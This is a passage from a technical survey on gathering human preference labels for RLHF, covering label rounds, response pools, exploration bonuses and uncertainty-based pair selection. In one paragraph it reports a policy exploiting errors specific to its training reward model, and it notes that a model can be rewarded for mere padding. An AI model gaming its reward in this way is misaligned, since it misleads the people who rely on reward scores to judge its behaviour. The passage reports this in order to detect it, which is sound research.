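To deal with the first two problems, they trained two more models with identical settings and equal amounts of data. One used about 44,000 comparisons from the original model. The other used about 15,000 of these, 15,000 from the weekly rounds, and 15,000 from an intermediate stage in which the reward model picked the best of several responses, usually 16, to show people. Crowdworkers again clearly preferred the model trained on the mixture. This is good evidence for collecting some labels later, but not for the weekly rounds in particular, since the intermediate stage may have produced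 much of the gain. The last caveat also still applies, because the original comparisons were the oldest and any improvement in the crowdworkers' judgment would favour the mixture.

### What developers do now

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, states that production RLHF is "rarely a single pass", but gives no figures. The most detailed recent account is Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which describes 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After each release, Meta collected conversations with the new version, sent a selection to annotators, retrained the reward models, and trained the next version. In late 2024, new batches of comparisons arrived about once a month.

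Each new reward model was trained on all the batches so far. Accuracy on the September batch was 72.5% for the model trained in September and 74.2% for the one trained on everything up to December, so adding newer labels did not make the model worse at predicting the older ones. Nie and colleagues attribute this to keeping the annotation guidelines nearly constant. The result is consistent with the argument for keeping old labels when people's preferences have not changed.

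Other developers buy no labels. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for training an open model, takes its prompts from a public dataset and its scores from a publicly available reward model. The policy generates new responses throughout training, but no person compares them.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a reward model built with several rounds of human checking. These rounds favoured pairs similar to those the current reward model had ranked wrongly or with low confidence. Because the pairs came from public collections, the selection followed the reward model's mistakes rather than the drift of any particular policy. A developer who adopts such a model is therefore relying on labels for other policies' responses, however carefully people checked them.

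These documents cover one company's entertainment product and two open projects. They do not show how often the leading laboratories collect labels for their main assistants.

### How few rounds are enough?

Agarwal, Ghuge and Nagarajan (2022), in *Batched Dueling Bandits*, study a learner that must commit to a whole batch of comparisons before seeing any of the results. Their simplest algorithm works as follows:

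1. Compare every pair of remaining options the same number of times.
2. Drop any option that lost to another by more than chance would explain.
3. Multiply the number of comparisons per pair by T^(1/B), where T is the total number of comparisons and B is the number of rounds, and repeat.

With 10,000 comparisons and four rounds, each surviving pair gets 10 comparisons, then 100, then 1,000, until the budget runs out. The early rounds remove the obvious losers cheaply, and the later ones separate close rivals. The bound on total regret is of order

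K² × T^(1/B) × log T / ε

where K is the number of options and ε is the best option's narrowest winning margin, measured as its win probability minus one half. For 10,000 comparisons, the factor T^(1/B) is 100 with two rounds, 10 with four and 2.8 with nine. It can never fall below 1, so further rounds bring little improvement. About log T rounds, or nine in this case, nearly match the guarantee for a learner that adapts after every comparison.

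Agarwal and colleagues also prove that the factor T^(1/B) is unavoidable, so using only one or two rounds can lead to high regret. *An Asymptotically Optimal Batched Algorithm for the Dueling Bandit Problem* (2022) tightens the upper bound on regret to order K² log² K + K log T, still using order log T rounds. The improvement is large when there are many options and a long run of comparisons.

These proofs assume fixed preferences, which is reasonable when the policy is what drifts. They also assume a fixed set of options, which doesn't fit RLHF. Nine rounds may be enough to sort the responses a developer already has, but each round of training produces new ones.

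Results for changing problems are much less encouraging. *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2019) studies ordinary bandits, where the learner observes a payoff instead of a winner, and lets the payoffs change in the worst possible way. Regret is then at least of order T/B, so halving this lower bound requires twice as many rounds. The bound is too pessimistic for RLHF, where the quality of a given response stays the same. The theory therefore suggests that a handful of rounds can capture most of the benefit of constant adaptation, but it cannot determine how many are needed when the policy keeps producing new responses.

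### Near-duplicates and late labels

A developer chooses all the pairs in a batch before seeing any of their labels. Suppose the reward model's predictions are uncertain about whether people like a bulleted summary at the end of an answer. A rule that picks the 500 most uncertain pairs might pick 200 that test this one question, even though 20 labels could have settled it.

Ziegler and colleagues point out that standard methods for choosing varied batches apply here, because the human labels train only the reward model, which is an ordinary supervised-learning task. *B-Pref* includes an option that shortlists uncertain pairs and then chooses a spread-out subset of them. Nie and colleagues at Meta remove prompts that are very similar to others and cap each character at 3% of the conversations. This reduces repetition among prompts, but two different prompts can still raise the same question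 about style.

Continuous collection avoids large batches, but the responses being compared are out of date by the time training uses their labels. Ziegler and colleagues kept their requests at least 1,000 labels ahead of the schedule so that labelers stayed busy. In the 10,000-label example, training needs the 9,500th label three quarters of the way through. The system would have requested it when the schedule reached 8,500, about 57% of the way through, so the responses would be out of date by nearly a fifth of the run. The delay would be shorter in their 60,000-label experiments, where 1,000 labels were a much smaller share of the total.

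When labels are collected in rounds, the policy stays fixed while people work. Slow labelers delay the project, but their labels still compare outputs from the latest policy when they arrive. The labels then go out of date as the next training run changes the policy.

Prompts can also go out of date. In a conversation, the prompt includes the model's earlier replies, so it changes as the policy changes. Nie and colleagues trained two models from the same checkpoint, one on prompts from the latest version's conversations and one on prompts from earlier versions' conversations. In a test on real users, the model trained on recent prompts had 10.6% more engagement among active users and scored 1.6% higher on a measure of how regularly people used the product. The test varied the prompts used for reinforcement learning, not those sent to labelers, but it suggests that new comparisons should start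 from recent conversations too.

### Signs that a new round is due

A developer can decide when to run each round as training proceeds. Monitoring the KL divergence and the disagreement among reward models requires no new labels, so the developer can use them to decide when to collect a small test batch. Accuracy on that batch can then help the developer decide whether to collect a full round. The evidence for these signals is indirect, because Bai and colleagues followed a roughly weekly schedule and Nie and colleagues began a new cycle after each release.

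Developers who use KL divergence to decide when to request new comparisons should measure it from the checkpoint that supplied the latest ones. Subtracting two distances from the starting policy can miss large changes, because the policy can change a great deal while staying equally far from its start. Bai and colleagues found that, for much of training, the reward model's score rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, so doubling the gain in score took about four times the divergence. KL divergence therefore tracks how far optimisation has gone, but it doesn't show when the reward model stops being accurate. It would also rise if the policy started opening its responses with "Certainly", even though the old labels would remain almost as useful.

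**Accuracy on fresh labeled pairs** is the most direct test. Nie and colleagues trained a reward model on data up to September 2024. It was right on 72.5% of the September pairs but only 57.2% of the October ones. After they added the October data, accuracy on the October pairs rose to 72.1%.

Policy drift probably explains only part of that drop. Steady drift should have made the September model less accurate each month, but it was right on 55.8% of the November pairs and 57.5% of the December ones. Its accuracy had limited room to fall because guessing would give 50%, but each batch may also have had its own mix of users, characters and questions.

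Accuracy can also fall because better responses are harder to tell apart. Bai and colleagues report that their final reward model, trained on data from all three stages, was 74% accurate on pairs from the original model but 67% accurate on pairs from the weekly rounds. A developer should therefore check whether retraining on part of the new batch improves accuracy on the rest, without expecting accuracy to return to its old level.

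With 200 fresh pairs, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a drop like the one at Meta. Noisy labels can hide smaller changes. In another experiment, Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each pair. Training improved a reward model's measured accuracy by at most about 1 point when the test used one annotator's answer, but by about 4 points when it used only pairs on which all three agreed. A reliable test may therefore need three labels per pair, though the developer can add those labels to the training data afterwards.

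Rising disagreement between reward models can signal that it is time to request new comparisons. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half, fitted a reward model to each half, and trained a policy against one of the two. Scores from both models rose together for about 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used for training gave higher scores than the held-out model, a sign that the policy was exploiting errors specific to the training model. But two models fitted to the same people's judgments share those people's biases. If labelers reward padding, both models will too, so their scores can keep rising together even when the policy is only adding padding.

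Nie and colleagues now watch for a similar gap. The twelfth version of their model beat the old one on reward-model score 70.7% of the time on user conversations but only 43.7% of the time on internal test conversations. When they released it, engagement among active users fell by 2.9%. They have since tried to keep such win rates below 65%, and the next three versions did better. The 65% limit is based on a single failure in a product built for engagement, so other developers would need to find their own limit.

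## Deciding which models supply the responses to compare

A selection rule can only pick pairs from its candidate pool. Suppose a policy now ends every answer to a medical question with a long list of warnings, which an older checkpoint never did. If the pool holds responses from only one of these models, labelers can't compare answers with the list to answers without it.

Developers can take responses from the current policy, older checkpoints, other models, or a mixture of these. They can also generate N responses to a prompt and keep the one the reward model scores highest (best-of-N sampling).

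### Comparisons of abandoned behaviour

Systems that train robots usually store past behaviour in a replay buffer for reuse in training, and selection rules often search this buffer for clips to compare. In *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) found that these rules tend to pick clips of things the current policy no longer does, a problem they call query-policy misalignment. Labels on such clips may improve the reward model overall, but they have little influence on what the robot learns next.

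In their simplest demonstration, a simulated agent had to cross a square to reach a goal, with at most eight labels available for training. Picking clips at random from the buffer, or picking the ones that several reward models disagreed on most, often produced questions about parts of the square that the agent no longer visited. The agent learned faster when the clips came from its latest attempts.

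Hu and colleagues built this remedy into a method called QPA and tested it on nine simulated robot tasks. A program that always chose the clip with the higher true reward acted as the labeler. On most tasks, QPA picks random pairs from the latest 10 episodes. The main baseline, PEBBLE, searches a pool of 100 episodes for pairs on which three reward models disagree. Some of the results, averaged over five runs with standard deviations, were:

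| Task and number of labels | PEBBLE | QPA | Training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker, walking (100) | 389 ± 163 | 803 ± 133 | 949 ± 22 |
| Cheetah, running (100) | 521 ± 162 | 653 ± 109 | 812 ± 60 |
| Four-legged robot, running (1,000) | 410 ± 114 | 496 ± 139 | 660 ± 129 |
| Opening a drawer, % success (3,000) | 58 ± 41 | 65 ± 43 | 92 ± 17 |

QPA had the higher average on every task, though on the drawer task the difference is tiny compared with the spread of results. QPA also trains the policy more often on recent behaviour and cuts 20 shorter pairs out of each labeled pair, so the pool does not account for the whole gap. But when Hu and colleagues changed only the pool on three of the walking and running tasks, PEBBLE improved considerably. QPA also did better in a small test on the cheetah task with 100 labels from two people.

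They then drew 20% or 50% of the pairs from the whole buffer, in case some of them showed better behaviour, but performance fell. This is evidence against labelling a policy's own past behaviour, not against mixed pools in general. A replay buffer holds only what the robot has already tried, much of it worse than what it does now, whereas another language model may write better responses than the policy can.

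A pool can also be too small. Shrinking it from 10 episodes to 5 did not always help, and Hu and colleagues suspect that clips from so few episodes were too similar to be informative.

They support their approach with an error bound. If the reward model's average error on the current policy's behaviour is at most ε, it adds at most ε / (1 - γ) to the error in the policy's estimated long-run reward, where γ is the weight on each step's reward relative to the previous step's. The experiments use γ = 0.99, which makes the bound 100ε. Errors on behaviour that the policy never shows do not affect the bound. However, the bound covers only how accurately training can evaluate the current policy, and improving the policy means moving to behaviour it rarely shows. *OPRIDE* (2026), a method for choosing comparisons from a fixed dataset, therefore selects the pairs that reveal most about the best policy.

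### Policy coverage

Policy coverage describes how well the sampling distribution includes the responses that a better policy would give. Theorists usually measure it by the smallest number C for which

π_good(a) ≤ C × π_sampling(a)

holds for every response a. If C is 1, the two distributions are identical, and higher values mean worse coverage. Suppose a good policy gives a certain kind of answer half the time, but the sampling policy gives it once in 200 responses. C is then at least 100, and 1,000 comparisons include only about 10 such answers. If the sampling policy never gives that kind of answer, C is infinite.

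The value depends on which good policy one means. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) mentions several variants, including a global one and one restricted to policies within a limited KL divergence of the starting policy.

C can be very large even when the starting policy can write every response. The best policy's probabilities depend on exp(reward / β), so when rewards differ by at most 1 and β is 0.1, C can be as high as exp(10), or about 22,000.

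### How fresh responses improve coverage

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, prove that on-policy collection can improve coverage from round to round without any deliberate exploration. They analyse a simple form of repeated DPO:

1. Sample a batch of prompts and take two responses to each from the current policy.
2. Ask a labeler to compare each pair.
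3. Fit a new policy to this batch, with the original policy still as DPO's reference point.
4. Repeat with the new policy.

Each fit uses only the latest batch, presumably to simplify the proof.

Let r be the distance between the current policy's parameters and those of the best policy. After a round of n comparisons, the new squared distance is at most of order C(r) / n, where C(r) is the worst coverage of any policy within distance r. As the policy gets closer to the best one, its coverage improves, so the next round is more informative and brings the policy closer still.

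The effect can be strong, as in a toy calculation where C(r) = exp(2r), a crude upper bound from the paper, and all other constants are 1. With a starting distance of 2 and 100 comparisons per round, the bound on the distance falls to 0.74, 0.21, 0.12 and 0.11 over four rounds. Using all 400 comparisons on the starting policy's responses gives 0.37, and reaching 0.11 that way would take about 4,300 comparisons. With only 10 comparisons per round, the bound after the first round is 2.34, which is above the starting distance, so each batch has to be large enough to overcome the poor coverage at the start.

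The general result has the same pattern. To get within a distance ε of the best parameters, a developer who samples only from the starting policy needs, in the worst case, a number of labels of order

C / ε²

On-policy collection needs about log(R / ε) rounds, where R limits the starting distance. The total number of labels is of the order of the larger of

R² / ε² and C × log(R / ε)

With C = 1,000, R = 5 and ε = 0.1, this is about 3,900 labels instead of 100,000, ignoring constants and other logarithmic factors.

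The theorem assumes that labels follow the Bradley-Terry formula and that the best policy differs from the starting one by a factor of exp(a linear function of known features). It also assumes that the best policy varies its responses along every feature and that coverage worsens with distance in a regular way. The comparison above also requires β to be about 1/R. Even under these assumptions, the proof's condition on batch size contains a constant of about 2,800 before accounting for the number of features. The theorem is therefore not useful for choosing a real batch size, though it is still a good reason to collect labels in rounds.

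Under a further assumption about how quickly coverage improves, Kim and colleagues suggest collecting many labels early, when coverage is poor, and many at the end, when the remaining errors are small, with smaller batches in between. Ziegler and colleagues' schedule for GPT-2 matches only the first half of this advice, since they collected almost no labels near the end.

Kim and colleagues also trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model to summarise text, with a larger reward model as the labeler. On-policy DPO kept improving over five rounds. A version that went through the first round's comparisons five times soon stopped improving and then got worse. But the on-policy version had five times as many labels, so this does not test how best to use a fixed number of labels. Their chat experiment has the same problem. Three on-policy rounds raised an 8-billion-parameter model's win rate on AlpacaEval,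 a chat benchmark, from 32.0% to 45.4%, while three passes over a single dataset raised it to 41.3%.

Their paper also proposes taking half of each batch from a fixed distribution that spreads labels over response features. In theory, this removes the dependence on C and needs only two rounds. However, it requires solving an optimisation problem over the possible responses to every prompt, which is impractical for a language model. Their experiments do not include this method.

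### When the policy offers too little variety

The main risk of on-policy collection is that the policy may never produce a better kind of response, and the theorem's condition on batch size makes this easy to miss. If each response has a one-in-a-million chance of being the better kind, 10,000 comparisons of two responses each have only a 2% chance of including one. More rounds will not help much unless training on the labels for other responses happens to make the better kind more likely.

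Training often reduces variety further, which is why Bai and colleagues gave their crowdworkers several versions of the policy. If a policy writes 95% of its answers in one style and the two responses are sampled independently, only 9.5% of pairs will contrast that style with another. At 99%, only about 2% will. In the remaining pairs, the responses may differ by little more than a few words, and a labeler's choice between them may be close to random.

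*Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) reports that on-policy responses were 3 times as effective as a fixed dataset for Llama-3 but only 0.4 times as effective for Zephyr. It attributes this difference to training having an early stage, which benefits from varied responses, and a later stage, which benefits from high-quality ones. On this view, a model that has not yet learned what people want gains little from comparisons between its own poor answers.

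The benefit of on-policy responses may also depend on the task. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) finds that they help most when answers are objectively right or wrong, as in mathematics, and make little difference for open-ended tasks such as creative writing. Automatic checks can often replace human labelers in mathematics, so on-policy sampling may matter least for the tasks that most need human judgment.

### Exploration bonuses

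An exploration bonus changes the training objective so that the policy produces more untried responses. In a common design, developers fit the reward model by minimising

label error - κ × max over policies of [average reward - β × KL(policy, starting policy)]

where κ sets the strength of the bonus. The idea is to be optimistic about whatever the labels leave open. The reward model gives untested responses high scores, the policy tries them, and labelers then correct the scores that were too high.

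Li, Oh and Li (2025) prove in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* that this design does not encourage exploration. With the usual KL penalty, it yields the same policies as training without a bonus, because raising every reward equally increases the bonus without affecting the fit to the labels or giving the policy a reason to prefer one response to another. With some other penalties, the bonus discourages exploration by most strongly favouring responses that the starting policy already writes often.

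Li and colleagues acknowledge that several published bonuses work anyway, because their practical versions use approximations. Two of these lower the probability of responses sampled from the starting policy, which leaves more probability for unfamiliar ones.

The General Exploratory Bonus is designed to produce this otherwise accidental effect. In its simplest form, it penalises the average probability that the new policy assigns to the starting policy's responses. Li and colleagues apply the penalty only to responses that lost their comparisons, so that the winners keep gaining probability.

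The experiment covered two models, each trained for three rounds with a reward model as the labeler. The uncorrected bonus gave the same win rates as DPO, 78.42% for the Mistral model and 73.11% for the Llama model, as the proof predicts. Three versions of the new bonus gave win rates of 79.7% to 81.0% for Mistral and 74.3% to 75.0% for Llama. These gains are small, and variety barely changed by one measure. The proportion of distinct word pairs in Llama's or Mistral's sampled responses went from 27.0% to between 26.9% and 27.4%.

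The bonus helped more on difficult mathematics. Li and colleagues removed about 5,000 training problems that a 7-billion-parameter model could solve within two attempts and kept the other 12,000. They then measured how often the trained model solved a test problem at least once in 16 attempts. The average over three benchmarks was 56.9% with DPO and between 61.9% and 62.8% with the bonus. Exploration should matter most here, because the policy rarely produces a correct answer by chance. But an automatic checker supplied these labels, and people may judge unfamiliar responses less reliably.

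This bonus ignores how often labelers have already compared similar responses. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, therefore calculate theirs from past comparisons. They convert each response into 512 numbers using the model's internal activations, and represent a pair by the difference ψ between its two lists of numbers. The bonus for a pair is

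b = w × √(ψᵀ V⁻¹ ψ)

where w sets the scale and V is a matrix that accumulates ψψᵀ over past comparisons. With one feature and V starting at 1, a pair with ψ = 1 gets a bonus of w. After 99 comparisons of such pairs, V is 100 and the bonus falls to 0.1w. A pair that differs in some untested way keeps a high bonus.

In DEPO, the practical version of this method, the bonus applies to responses that labelers have already compared. Once training has lowered an uncertain response's probability far enough, the bonus strengthens the push to raise it again, so that a few unlucky labels do not eliminate a good kind of answer. The bonus does not directly affect responses that no policy has written yet.

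After three rounds, DEPO had a win rate of 41.6% on AlpacaEval, compared with 36.1% for DPO and 40.1% for the better of two earlier bonuses. On medium-difficulty programming problems, where test results supplied the labels, DEPO solved 18.8%, DPO 14.5%, and the better earlier bonus 15.2%. DEPO's comparisons were also more varied, with the ten main directions of variation accounting for 59% of the total variation, compared with 69% for DPO.

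It is unclear how much of the improvement over DPO comes from tracking past comparisons. With the default settings, the bonus b is about 0.02 for a typical pair, which the formula implies changes the push on a response by at most about 2%. The rest of the exploration term does not depend on b and may account for much of the improvement.

The theory has a similar weakness, because an expression that Zhang and colleagues present as an improvement is never smaller than the one it replaces. They prove a general regret bound that includes a term of order d√T for d features and T rounds. If every round's comparisons vary by at least m along every feature direction, the term becomes √(dT / m). But they scale the features so that the total variation is at most 1, so m cannot exceed 1/d. The two expressions are equal at m = 1/d, and √(dT / m) is larger when m is lower.

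### Filling the pool

Developers can generate many more responses than they pay people to compare. If 5% of a policy's responses to a prompt take an unusual approach, the chance of getting at least one of them is about 10% with two samples, 34% with eight, and 56% with 16. Kim and colleagues generated only two responses per prompt, so a selection rule would have only one possible pair for each prompt.

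Best-of-N sampling favours uncommon responses with high scores, including overrated ones. This is useful when people then check them, because further training would make these responses more common. However, keeping the best of 16 makes a response at most 16 times as common, so responses that the policy almost never writes remain rare.

Raising the sampling temperature also increases variety, because the model picks less probable tokens more often. If two tokens have probabilities of 90% and 10% at a temperature of 1, a temperature of 0.7 reduces the less likely one to about 4%, and a temperature of 1.3 raises it to about 16%. Kim and colleagues used 0.9 for their summaries. The effect applies to every token, so a high temperature can fill a long answer with mistakes that the policy would not make in normal use, and labelers may then choose the response with fewer of them.

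Other models can supply responses that the policy cannot write. In *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used 17 open models and collected eight responses to each prompt, four of them from the policy at a high temperature. An AI judge scored the responses, and the researchers trained the policy with DPO on 30,000 pairs. They recommend mixing the policy's own responses with those of other models, and choosing pairs with two high scores and a moderate gap between them. Together, these rules raised the average benchmark score by 2.46 points, but that figure does not isolate the effect of mixing. *ActiveUltraFeedback* uses a larger pool of 30 models.

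Older versions of the policy seem to be a worse source of responses. Zhang and colleagues got a win rate of 92.5% after three rounds when they took both responses from the current policy. When they paired a response from the previous round's policy with one from the starting policy, the win rate was 91.7% and the average reward was also lower. They suggest that such pairs can be too easy to compare. This fits the robot results, in which adding clips of old behaviour hurt performance.

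Comparisons that use other models' responses can also be too easy. *STAIR* (2025), a study of robot tasks with several stages, found that people clearly preferred clips that started later in the task. Comparing an early clip with a late one therefore reveals little about what the robot should do at either stage. Similarly, if a much stronger model wins nearly every comparison, the reward model may learn to recognise that model's formatting instead of what makes its answers better.

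There is no well-tested figure for how much of the pool should come from elsewhere. *SAIL* (Ding, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) studied the reverse case, adding newly sampled responses to a fixed dataset. Its best results on a 0.5-billion-parameter model came with about 30% new responses, but it focused on shares up to 30% to limit training time. Larger shares generally worked better when a reward model labeled the responses, but training could become unstable above 30% when the policy labeled its own.

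A sensible default is to take most responses from the current policy and the rest from other models of similar or somewhat higher quality. The share from other models should be larger early in training, or when the policy's answers to the same prompt are nearly identical. A trial batch of a few hundred pairs, each comparing the policy with another model, can help set this share. If the other models win almost every time, switching to weaker models or using fewer responses from the current ones would make the comparisons more informative.

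## Picking pairs by uncertainty and by disagreement

A selection rule scores every pair in the candidate pool by estimating how much the reward model would learn from a label. Uncertainty-based selection computes this score from a single reward model, using either how close its prediction is to 50% or how wide the error bar is on its estimate of the reward gap. Disagreement-based selection fits several reward models to the same labels and picks the pairs on which their predictions differ most.

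Many papers call both approaches "uncertainty-based". In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) apply the term to disagreement among reward models. In *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024) measure what they call epistemic uncertainty with a rule known as Bayesian active learning by disagreement. The distinction matters because the two approaches can choose very different pairs with the same budget.

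### Predictive entropy

The cheapest score is the entropy of one reward model's prediction. If the model gives response a a probability p of beating response b, the entropy in bits is

H(p) = -p log₂ p - (1 - p) log₂ (1 - p)

If p is the predicted probability that a labeler prefers the first response, the entropy of the label is 1 bit when p is 50%, 0.84 bits at 73% and 0.29 bits at 95%. The uncertainty rule computes this entropy for every pair and sends the highest-scoring pairs to labelers. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, these are the pairs with the smallest predicted reward gaps. The rule requires no extra training, and it also works with DPO, where the policy's own probabilities supply the rewards.

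A reward model may predict 50% because it was trained on few relevant labels, or because it was trained on thousands that were evenly split. Another label helps much more in the first case, but the entropy is 1 bit in both.

### Error bars on the reward gap

An error bar separates the two cases. The calculation is simplest when the reward is a weighted sum of known features. The error bar on the reward gap is then proportional to the same expression as DEPO's exploration bonus,

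√(ψᵀ V⁻¹ ψ)

where ψ is the difference between the two responses' features and V accumulates past comparisons. Suppose the reward model predicts a gap of zero for two pairs, but the error bar is 0.2 for one and 2 for the other. The plausible win probabilities run from 45% to 55% for the first pair and from 12% to 88% for the second. Both pairs have the same entropy, but only the second leaves much to learn.

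In this linear setting, the error bar depends on which pairs people have compared, not on their answers. A developer can therefore update V after choosing each pair in a batch, before any labels arrive, to avoid choosing many pairs that test the same feature.

Picking pairs with wide error bars can also waste labels. If the estimated reward gap is 8 and the error bar is ±2, the labeler will choose the same response more than 99% of the time for any gap between 6 and 10.

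### Two pairs and five reward models

Suppose five reward models, all fitted to the same labels, predict the probability that a beats b in two pairs.

| | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|
| Five predictions | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 10%, 10%, 50%, 90%, 90% |
| Entropy of the average prediction | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Variance of the predictions | 0 | 0.128 |
| Expected information gain | 0 bits | 0.42 bits |

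The entropy of the five models' average prediction ranks the pairs equally. Ensemble variance, the average squared distance of the predictions from their mean, ranks pair B first.

So does expected information gain, which Melo and colleagues calculate for an ensemble as

H(average prediction) - average of H(each prediction)

The first term measures the total uncertainty about the label. The second measures the part due to noise in the labelers' judgments, which would remain even if we knew which reward model was right. For pair B, the terms are 1 and about 0.58.

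Information gain also measures how much a label is expected to reveal about which reward model is right. If the five models start with weights of 20% each and the labeler picks a in pair B, Bayes' rule changes the weights to 4%, 4%, 20%, 36% and 36%. A label on pair A leaves all five at 20%.

Choosing pairs by variance usually gives much the same selection as choosing by information gain, but the two differ when one response is the clear favourite. If two models give a response a 40% and a 60% chance of being preferred, the variance is 0.01 and the information gain is about 0.03 bits. If they give it 1% and 21%, the variance is the same but the gain is about 0.09 bits, because seeing that response preferred would be strong evidence against the first model.

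When the error bar s on the reward gap is small, the two scores are approximately

information gain ≈ 0.72 × p(1 - p) × s²

variance ≈ p²(1 - p)² × s²

Entropy uses only p, the error-bar rule uses only s, and these two scores use both. If two pairs have equally wide error bars, the label on the closer one is more informative, because p(1 - p) is highest at 50%. The problem with picking by entropy is that it selects close pairs even when their error bars are already narrow.

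Zhou and Biyik compared three of these rules on 12 simulated control tasks, using five ways of estimating uncertainty and simulated labels that were wrong roughly 5% to 15% of the time. Information gain did best overall, followed by disagreement and then entropy. Zhou and Biyik define disagreement as the variance in the models' predicted winners, not in their predicted probabilities. By this definition, two models that predict 49% and 51% disagree completely. This makes the rule favor close calls, which may partly explain why it did worse than information gain.

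### Labels are noisiest on close pairs

If labelers follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the probability that two of them give the same answer is

p² + (1 - p)²

The chance that two independent labels of the same pair agree is 91% for a reward gap of 3, 61% for a gap of 1, and 50% for a tie. Melo and colleagues put typical agreement among labelers at 60% to 75%. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) built a simulated labeler from human comparisons, and it gave the same answer about 62% of the time when it labeled a pair twice. Both results are averages over whole sets of comparisons. Agreement is probably lower on the pairs that an entropy rule selects, provided their rewards are as close as the reward model estimates.

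Suppose people prefer response a to response b 52% of the time. Establishing that a is preferred would take about 2,400 labels on that pair, compared with about 20 if the rate were 70%. A reward model needs fewer labels per pair because it pools evidence from similar pairs. But ranking the 52% pair correctly would do little to improve the policy, since people barely care which response they get.

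Letting labelers declare a tie reduces the waste, because a tie is more informative than a forced choice that could go either way. Christiano and colleagues allowed contractors to mark two clips as equally good, and trained the reward model to predict 50% for those pairs. They discarded pairs that contractors could not compare at all.

### How to build an ensemble

The reward models in an ensemble need to differ where the labels leave the reward uncertain. Christiano and colleagues used bootstrapping to do this, fitting each model to a random sample of the labels. Each sample was drawn with replacement and was the same size as the full set, so it repeated some labels and left out about 37% of the full set. To choose comparisons, they drew many pairs of clips, had every model predict the winner, and requested labels for the pairs whose predictions had the highest variance across models. They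 call this selection method "a crude approximation" and would have preferred to estimate how much each answer would help with the task.

Training several complete reward models takes a lot of compute when each is a large language model. It takes less compute to run one large network and add many small networks, called heads, that convert its output into a reward. Melo and colleagues use heads with a few million parameters each and keep the large network frozen, so training does not change it. They can therefore run it once on every response, store the outputs, and train all the heads on them.

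Dwaracherla and colleagues use an epistemic neural network, which has an extra input that selects one of several possible reward functions. In their version, this input selects one of ten heads on top of Gemini Nano, a small Google language model. The heads start from different random weights, and training penalises them for moving away from those weights. The heads come to agree where there are enough labels to outweigh the penalty, and stay close to their different starting points where labels are scarce.

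Asghari and colleagues use 100 heads. Each head sums the outputs of a small, fixed random network and a larger network trained on the labels. Where the labels constrain the sum, the trained network learns to compensate for the random one, but elsewhere much of the randomness remains. Together, the heads add less than 5% to a reward model of about 9 billion parameters.

The number of heads affects how well a rule can rank pairs. If the heads' predictions for a pair follow a bell curve, the estimated variance is typically off by about 70% with five heads, 47% with ten, and 14% with 100. A rule that picks the pair with the highest estimated variance from thousands will therefore often pick one whose variance is overestimated, especially with few heads.

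### The infomax rule

Infomax applies ensemble variance to the responses for a single prompt. In the version by Dwaracherla and colleagues, it works as follows:

1. Sample 100 responses to the prompt from the language model.
2. Draw 30 values of the extra input at random. There are only ten heads, so some come up more than once.
3. Score every response with each head drawn.
4. For each of the 4,950 possible pairs, convert each head's two scores into a win probability using the Bradley-Terry formula.
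5. Calculate the variance of those probabilities for each pair.
6. Send the pair with the highest variance to a labeler.

The system did this for 32 prompts at a time and then updated the reward model. The large network processes each response only once, so comparing thousands of pairs adds little computation. Asghari and colleagues apply the same rule to 16 responses from the current policy, which gives 120 possible pairs per prompt.

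In one of the paper's examples, the task was to say whether a comment about getting water from vegetables and berries was positive or negative. The pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral." A labeler's choice between the second two would help settle the right answer. However, the examples come from heads that had not yet been trained on any labels, so their disagreement mostly reflects how differently the large network represents the two responses, not anything the heads have learned about people's preferences.

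Infomax did very well early in the experiments by Dwaracherla and colleagues but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling, which favours responses that might be the best. They suggest that infomax keeps selecting responses that earlier labels have already shown to be poor. If one response is clearly bad, learning exactly how bad it is can reduce the variance without changing which response the policy should give.

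### Bayesian reward models

A Bayesian reward model has a probability distribution over its parameters instead of a single best value for each. Each set of parameters drawn from this distribution defines a reward model, so several draws can serve as an ensemble.

One way to get such a distribution is the Laplace approximation. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025) fit the reward model as usual, then measure how sharply the training loss curves upward as each parameter moves away from its best value. The sharper the curve, the more precisely the labels determine the parameter. The inverse of this curvature gives the parameters' variances, which they use to calculate an error bar for any predicted win probability.

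Storing the curvature takes a table with one row and one column per parameter, so Cercola and colleagues store it only for the last layer. That layer has about 512 parameters, which makes a table of roughly 260,000 entries. But in their language-model experiment, they trained about 6 million of the reward model's parameters. The error bars leave out the uncertainty in nearly all of these, so they are probably too narrow.

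Their selection rule picks one response by Thompson sampling, then chooses an opponent based on both how strong the opponent looks and how uncertain the outcome is. With 1,400 simulated labels, the final reward model was 59.6% accurate when opponents were chosen by uncertainty alone and 59.3% when they were chosen by strength alone. With 3,500 labels, the figures were 58.7% and 63.5%, though from a single run. Choosing the most uncertain opponent therefore had no clear benefit in this experiment, which used a language model with only 70 million parameters.

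Zhou and Biyik's method, PreferenceEKF, updates its uncertainty after every label without retraining on the earlier ones. It works as follows:

1. Train a reward model briefly on eight labels and record how its parameters move.
2. Find the 200 main directions of movement and allow later learning only along these. Randomly chosen directions also work.
3. Represent the current belief about the best position along these directions as a bell curve, with a mean and a table of variances and covariances.
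4. Draw 100 reward models from this belief and request a label for the pair with the highest expected information gain.
5. Move the mean in proportion to the difference between the label and the prediction. The step is larger where the belief is uncertain and where the predicted win probability is close to 50%.
6. Narrow the belief to account for the new label, then repeat from step 4.

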